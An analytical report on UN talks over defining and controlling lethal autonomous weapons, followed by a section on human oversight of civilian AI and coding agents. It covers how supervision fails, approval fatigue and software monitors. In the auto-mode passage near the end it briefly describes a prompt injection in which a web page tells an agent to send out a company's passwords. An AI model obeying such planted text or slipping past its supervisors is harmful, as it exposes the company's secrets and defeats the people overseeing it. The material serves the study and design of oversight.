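The group's mandate refers to "lethal" weapons, but many participants did not want a weapon's lethality to decide whether rules applied to it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon rather than a characteristic of the weapon. In September 2025 the chair tried defining "lethal" as having the capacity to kill a person, and added that using a weapon only to injure people or destroy objects would not exclude it. That December he dropped the definition but kept the addition.

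The United States still wanted lethality in the main sentence and proposed the words "with lethal force". France opposed any definition of lethality because international humanitarian law has none. It also wanted the text to cover weapons that injure people or damage objects. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" and warned against reducing its scope.

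As a compromise, the sentence now mentions loss of life, as the United States wanted, but the chair confirmed that "capable of" applies to that phrase too. A weapon that has only ever destroyed empty vehicles therefore qualifies if it could kill someone.

Lundgren and Wood object that this makes the definition "far too broad". Many systems designed only to attack equipment can also kill people, for instance when debris from a drone they shoot down lands on a town. On this reading, almost every autonomous weapon with a gun or a warhead is lethal, so the word "lethal" excludes very little.

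They are probably right that the definition is broad, but its breadth matters less than they suggest as long as the rules that follow are selective. The December draft banned the use of LAWS only if they were, for example, inherently indiscriminate or had effects that nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. A ship's gun that occasionally drops debris would be a LAWS without being unlawful. This follows UNIDIR's old advice to describe weapons broadly first and decide later which uses to restrict, and France defended the paragraph on the same grounds. The breadth would become a problem if a treaty imposed a strict duty, such as human approval of every attack, on every weapon within the definition.

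### Control as a rule, not part of the definition

China's 2018 criteria made the absence of human control part of the definition. The Geneva text does not, which is sensible because people could not follow a rule to control these weapons if the definition covered only weapons beyond control. The chair's draft had separate boxes for the definition (Box I), existing law (Box II) and rules specific to LAWS (Box III). In December 2025 he moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from Box II to Box III.

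His reason was that Box II was for existing obligations. The move therefore touched on whether the law already requires such control or the group was adding a requirement, and governments still disagree about that.

The December draft listed measures for achieving human control. People in a responsible chain of command would make the legal assessments. They would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and would be able to deactivate the weapon in time unless it could destroy or disable itself. The system could not significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft thus treated weapons that evolve, which had concerned China, as something to regulate. The system-centric approach had more influence on these measures than on the definition.

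By August the chair was proposing "control and human judgment" instead, with the reference to context in its own paragraph. The new order separates "human" from "control", so control could come not only from a person, as in the old phrase, but also from a technical limit, such as software that keeps a drone inside a set area. In the next day's debate, according to the United Nations transcript, Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest continuing human control while the weapon operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that lawful use may require. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that human beings exercise the control.

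Larger cuts came in the last two days. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He tried to save a paragraph on concepts such as predictability, which mattered to many delegations, by explaining what the terms meant, but it did not survive intact. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States.

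These cuts mostly removed requirements for the weapon rather than for the people using it. A commander must still exercise judgement about what a weapon will do, but the text no longer requires the weapon to be predictable enough for the commander to judge. The existing ban on attacks whose effects nobody can limit may fill part of this gap.

### What governments think control requires

The Red Cross told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which need not mean direct control of the weapon itself. It derives this requirement from existing duties to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. But it considered all the listed measures necessary, even if their details vary, and wanted to restrict LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge becomes a military objective only through its use, purpose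 or location, and may be civilian again by the time the weapon arrives.

Turkey joined the consensus but interpreted the text more narrowly. It stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant, direct control at every phase. It also argued that a weapon may act by itself within parameters a person has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but would let each state decide its forms and methods. This would make it difficult to check whether a state has met the requirement, because a state that chooses its own method can always say it has.

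The United States focused mainly on the legal framework. Its directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and at Geneva it proposed tying the use of LAWS to the law that applies in armed conflict. The final text takes this approach. Bangladesh and Panama had wanted a broader reference to international law, which would have also included human rights law.

Supporters of a treaty want a more substantive requirement. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements, and the assurance that only a human could change the mission. Bangladesh accepted that control might be indirect but warned that it must not become "merely remote or procedural". Singapore opposed stronger wording, under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds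 to respond.

The drone gun that a commander leaves running overnight shows how much these readings differ. Turkey could regard her decisions about area and target type as sufficient, and Russia would leave the matter to her government. The Red Cross would ask whether she could anticipate and limit the gun's effects that night, and whether someone could switch it off. Bangladesh would want to know that she had judged the actual circumstances and not just signed a form. All of them can endorse the same wording, which is largely why it stayed in the text.

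### The November Review Conference

The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its text and decide what the group should do next. Support for negotiations had grown quickly by then. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including a majority of the convention's members (70 of 128).

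A majority supported negotiating a binding treaty, but the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to do so because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed it, JURIST reports. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework once the drafting is complete.

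The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Because it includes the second group, this figure is not directly comparable with September's 76. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and under the consensus rule its objection alone could block one.

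## What the supervision approach offers the study of AI oversight

The Geneva text covers only weapons, but hospitals, banks and software companies also have to decide how closely people should supervise a machine. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the loop terms as early as a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one. Since 2019, European officials and standards writers have adapted the terms for civilian AI, and some of the meanings have changed.

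### In the loop, on the loop and in command

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines name three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene in the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it.

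The guidelines omit the "out of the loop" category and add one that resembles the Dutch government's "wider loop". They also weaken the meaning of "on the loop". The supervisor of a drone gun is on the loop only if she can stop a particular shot in time, whereas under the guidelines a person may be on the loop if they shaped the design and watch the results. However, the group added the safeguard that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less people can oversee it.

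Another civilian definition, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), is based on how often a person takes part, so a human in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions. The examples on the Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), fit the default test used for weapons. A doctor who confirms every tumour that software finds in an X-ray is in the loop, because there is no diagnosis without her. An analyst who can release payments that a bank's software has blocked is on the loop, because the payments stay blocked if he does nothing.

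### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does not use the loop terms. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

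- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

The law is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where such software is especially likely to matter. A second check also adds little if both people look at the same blurred image. Patriot units showed this problem in 2003 when they confirmed one another's mistake.

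None of these requirements apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system on the market by the relevant date will fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For now, evidence about whether this kind of oversight works has to come from experiments and voluntary practice.

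### An ISO definition of autonomy

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines a system as autonomous only if it can modify its "intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. This threshold is about as demanding as the old British one for weapons. A Phalanx gun, whose goal never changes, would count as automated. The standard uses "heteronomous" for systems that operate under external constraints.

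It also has a scale of automation that depends on supervision. Gipiškis and colleagues list its levels, in ascending order, as no automation, assistance, and partial, conditional, high and full automation. Under conditional automation, an "external agent" must be ready to take over. That agent need not be human. In its description of related ISO work on controllability, the AI Standards Hub refers to a transfer of control to "a human or another external agent". A company could therefore meet this description by having one program supervise another, but Article 14 requires "natural persons".

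### What carries over from weapons

As with weapons, the supervision categories do not depend on the technology. The doctor is in the loop whether the software that reads her X-rays follows fixed rules or learned from a million images. Lists of technologies are harder to keep current. The 2026 regulation contains one so that authorities can record which kinds of AI system each inspection body is competent to assess. It has a code for generative AI and another for "emerging" technologies, "including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both, and people may not regard agents as emerging for long. A technical list still makes sense for this purpose, since inspectors need to understand the technology.

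Starting with the human role also makes an organisation settle who is responsible before it studies how a system works. A hospital that buys the X-ray software has to decide who confirms a suspected tumour on a Sunday night, and whether that person may overrule the software. If nobody is available, the hospital has found a problem that it would not have found by testing the software's accuracy.

Finally, the categories make very different systems comparable. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policy on weapons and road vehicles. The Pentagon required human judgement over the use of force, while the Department of Transportation no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needed a human driver. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far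 people can trust the machine's performance. The two departments could reasonably disagree about direct control, because many people expect driverless cars to save lives. The comparison shows this disagreement but cannot determine which level of supervision is right.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the comparison is unreliable because the answer depends on how someone draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. He wants the Pentagon to drop the loop terms and use meaningful human control as its standard for targeting. His objection is a good reason not to label whole systems, but it is weaker when a label refers to a particular action. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the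 driver is on the loop for braking and has full control of the steering.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose Claude language models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take people out of the loop entirely, and argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses. When Anthropic refused to drop its terms, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

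In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

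Anthropic could argue that it knew its models' weaknesses better than the Pentagon did, and the Pentagon could argue that an elected government should decide how its forces fight. Anthropic's limit was human-centric. It had to be, because the same model can write a logistics report or choose a target, and only the use differs. But the reason for the limit was technical, so the limit could change as models become more reliable. It also did not specify how much human involvement is enough.

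### A coding agent with access to live software

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, then writes code, runs commands and tests the results by itself. Suppose a train ticket company wants to let one work on its live booking service. UNIDIR's order of questions (human role, then tasks, then technology) suits this decision well.

The company's managers would first decide what role they want people to keep. They might require a named engineer to judge any change that could destroy customers' data or charge customers wrongly, and someone on duty at all hours who can stop the agent. They can set these requirements without knowing which model the agent uses.

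They would then identify the tasks that threaten this role, and only after that choose technical features. The result might look like this:

| Task | Can the company undo it? | Human role | Technical feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing code in a copy of the service | Yes | None during the work | The copy holds no real customer data |
| Releasing a change to the live service | Usually, if someone notices quickly | On the loop | The change reaches 1% of customers first |
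| Deleting customer data | Perhaps not | In the loop | The command fails without an engineer's approval |
| Changing the agent's own permissions or logs | Perhaps, but nobody may notice | People do it themselves | The agent has no password for these systems |

If the approval system breaks down, the agent cannot delete anything, just as a well-designed drone gun holds fire when it loses its link to the operator. The managers may also have to revise their first answer. If the agent releases 300 changes a day, an engineer cannot watch each one, and the company has to accept fewer releases or supervise only the riskier ones.

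The second column has no real counterpart for weapons, since nobody can reverse a strike. A company can restore an old version of its software, and a bank can release a payment it blocked by mistake, although the delay may already have harmed the customer. The ability to reverse actions makes on-the-loop supervision easier to defend in many civilian settings, provided the supervisor notices the problem in time.

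### Many small actions instead of one attack

A person who supervises a weapon can concentrate on the moment before it fires. An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one job, and any of them could do damage. If each action has the same small chance p of being harmful and slipping past the supervisor, independently of the others, then over n actions:

chance of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

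If p is one in a thousand, an invented figure, a single action carries a risk of 0.1% and a job of 500 actions carries a risk of about 39%. Approving every action would be impractical, because at 10 seconds each the engineer would need 83 minutes and would probably stop reading long before the end.

Danger can also come from a series of actions. An agent might copy the customer records to a new database, switch the booking service over to it, and later delete the old database as unused. Each step looks sensible, but if the copy was incomplete, the deletion destroys the only full set of records. The engineer who approves the deletion has no reason to think back to the copy.

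Supervision is harder when several agents work together. One may write a change, another review it and a third release it, while the engineer sees only the reviewer's summary. As with the six drones that each followed their rule correctly, the fault may lie in how the agents interact, and an engineer who supervises only one of them will not see it.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish a human who only monitors a system, one who acts once at the end of the process, and one who exchanges information with the system repeatedly. A person who approves a strike acts once at the end, while an engineer working with an agent may go back and forth with it all afternoon. The paper argues that all such arrangements involve an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. This seems plausible in the engineer's case, because after an afternoon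 of corrections she clearly had a hand in the outcome, but it is harder to reconstruct which of her choices or the agent's produced it.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Researchers have started to write scales for AI agents, similar to the scale Sharkey adapted for weapons. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column of the table below applies the default test to each level.

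| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs and the agent acts on command | The agent does nothing |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point | Depends on who has the task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The agent waits only where it needs an answer |
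| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails or reaches a risky step | Routine actions go ahead and risky ones wait |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has activity logs and an off switch | Everything goes ahead |

At level 4 the user is in the loop for risky steps and at most on the loop for the rest, so her role doesn't fit a single supervision category. She may set the conditions that make a step risky in advance, but if the agent has to recognise risky steps as it reaches them, she relies on the system she is supervising to alert her when supervision is needed. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for this level.

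The off switch at level 5 resembles a weapon's override but can be more dangerous to use. For example, stopping an agent halfway through reorganising a database may do more damage than letting it finish. Feng and colleagues ask what should happen after someone presses the switch, and Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state".

Others have quickly taken up the scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a separate scale, from AL0 to AL4, and matches it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

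The growing number of autonomy scales can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels, which are named after the user's role, with an older scheme by Morris and colleagues, which names each level after the AI's role. "Consultant" therefore means the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scheme and the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scheme. Anyone writing a policy that allows "consultant-level autonomy" has to specify whether the consultant is the user or the AI.

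A more basic objection is that a single ladder combines things that vary separately. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence and banking. Two of its authors had earlier written a five-level ladder for AI in software engineering. The new paper replaces it with eight dimensions and rates an agent's authority separately from how people oversee it. It proposes that trustworthiness depends on the fit between an agent's authority and the safeguards around it, so a higher level is not automatically better. An agent that can do anything inside an isolated copy of the booking service may need little supervision, while one that can only issue refunds may need a lot. The interviews suggest this idea but do not test it, and the sample was not representative.

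### How users supervise coding agents

Data on how people supervise AI agents in everyday use are becoming available. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default the agent asks permission for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. When the agent asked for permission, users approved 93% of requests.

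Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, the interruption rate was 5% for people with about 10 sessions and around 9% for experienced users. The supervision categories offer an explanation for both trends. As people gain experience, many seem to move from in the loop to on the loop, which means they stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This explanation is uncertain because the study compared newer users with more experienced ones, and people who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it.

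Watching may also become harder. The median stretch of work between a user's instructions lasted only 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Supervising a 45-minute run is more like the work of a Patriot crew, with long periods when nothing needs attention.

The 93% approval rate fits careful supervision as well as it fits automation bias. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful, a user who approves 930 refuses 70. Those 70 could include all 10 harmful requests or none, and the approval rate would be the same.

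### When software supervises software

Anthropic has since added an "auto mode" to Claude Code, in which software approves the agent's actions in place of the user. Gipiškis and colleagues had already listed two kinds of software supervisor: weaker but reliable AI systems, perhaps with occasional human review, and programs that apply fixed rules. Boredom does not affect software, which can check 500 actions as thoroughly as one.

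In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases under discussion. He worried less about accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, than about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A web page might contain text telling the agent to send out the company's passwords. If the supervising software reads the same page and has similar weaknesses, the attack may work on both.

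The default test still works when a program takes the supervisor's place, because the action either waits for the program's approval or does not. But a program cannot be held responsible for a mistake, so the tracing condition applies to whoever decides to rely on the program. That person makes a few general decisions, such as which actions the program may approve and how many missed errors are acceptable, so her job is closer to a commander's than a console operator's.

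### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world and questioned whether requiring human oversight does any good. Some of the policies restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

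Green first reviews evidence that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations of its output do not reliably help. He then argues that the policies also do harm, because they legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm to decide who receives a benefit can answer critics by pointing to the caseworker who checks each result. If the algorithm later harms someone, the caseworker may take the blame instead of the officials who bought it.

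He would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

Officials now accept part of this. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. An experiment by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) supports Green's first step. Personnel and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Advice from a "fair" AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still influenced their decisions, and they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The Lab concluded that attention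 should shift from individual overseers to the whole system around them. The experiment did not test Green's second step, that oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. Testing it would require comparing what agencies buy when such rules apply with what they buy when there are none.

His argument does not show that removing the overseer would make a flawed system safer. It applies best to caseworkers, who have to judge whether a prediction about one person is right and may never find out. An engineer watching a new release has a better chance of catching a mistake, because she can see within minutes whether customers can still buy tickets. Requiring evidence and public approval for every minor tool could also take attention away from dangerous ones.

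### Conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They proposed four conditions, which in the case of the booking service would work as follows:

- **Causal power:** the engineer can stop or reverse a change in time.
- **Epistemic access:** she can find out what the change does and what it might affect.
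- **Self-control:** she can act on her own judgement, and is not too tired or distracted to do so.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to prevent harm, not just to clear the queue of requests.

Several of the failures described earlier fit this list. The person in Article 36's example who fires whenever a light comes on has causal power but no epistemic access. An operator whose missile arrives in 8 seconds lacks the time for either. Some of the professionals in the EU Policy Lab's experiment arguably lacked fitting intentions, and better software would not have changed that.

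The conditions also help interpret Article 14. Its provisions on overriding and stopping a system give the overseer causal power, and those on understanding and interpreting it give her epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias contributes something to self-control, although it does not prevent the bias. The article does not deal with the overseer's intentions, and its requirements apply mainly to the system's design. An employer that rewards engineers for approving changes quickly could undermine their oversight without altering the software.

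Establishing whether an overseer meets the conditions is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the booking service has a stop button. The company could test whether anyone would press it by using a copy of the service, for safety, planting 20 harmful changes among the agent's ordinary requests, and counting how many the engineers refuse.

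If the engineers refuse 12 of the 20 planted errors, they catch 60% of them, a figure that can't be worked out from the 93% approval rate. The result holds only for those engineers, that workload and that version of the agent, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model. Planted errors also become more necessary as agents improve, because engineers who rarely see a real mistake get little practice at spotting one.
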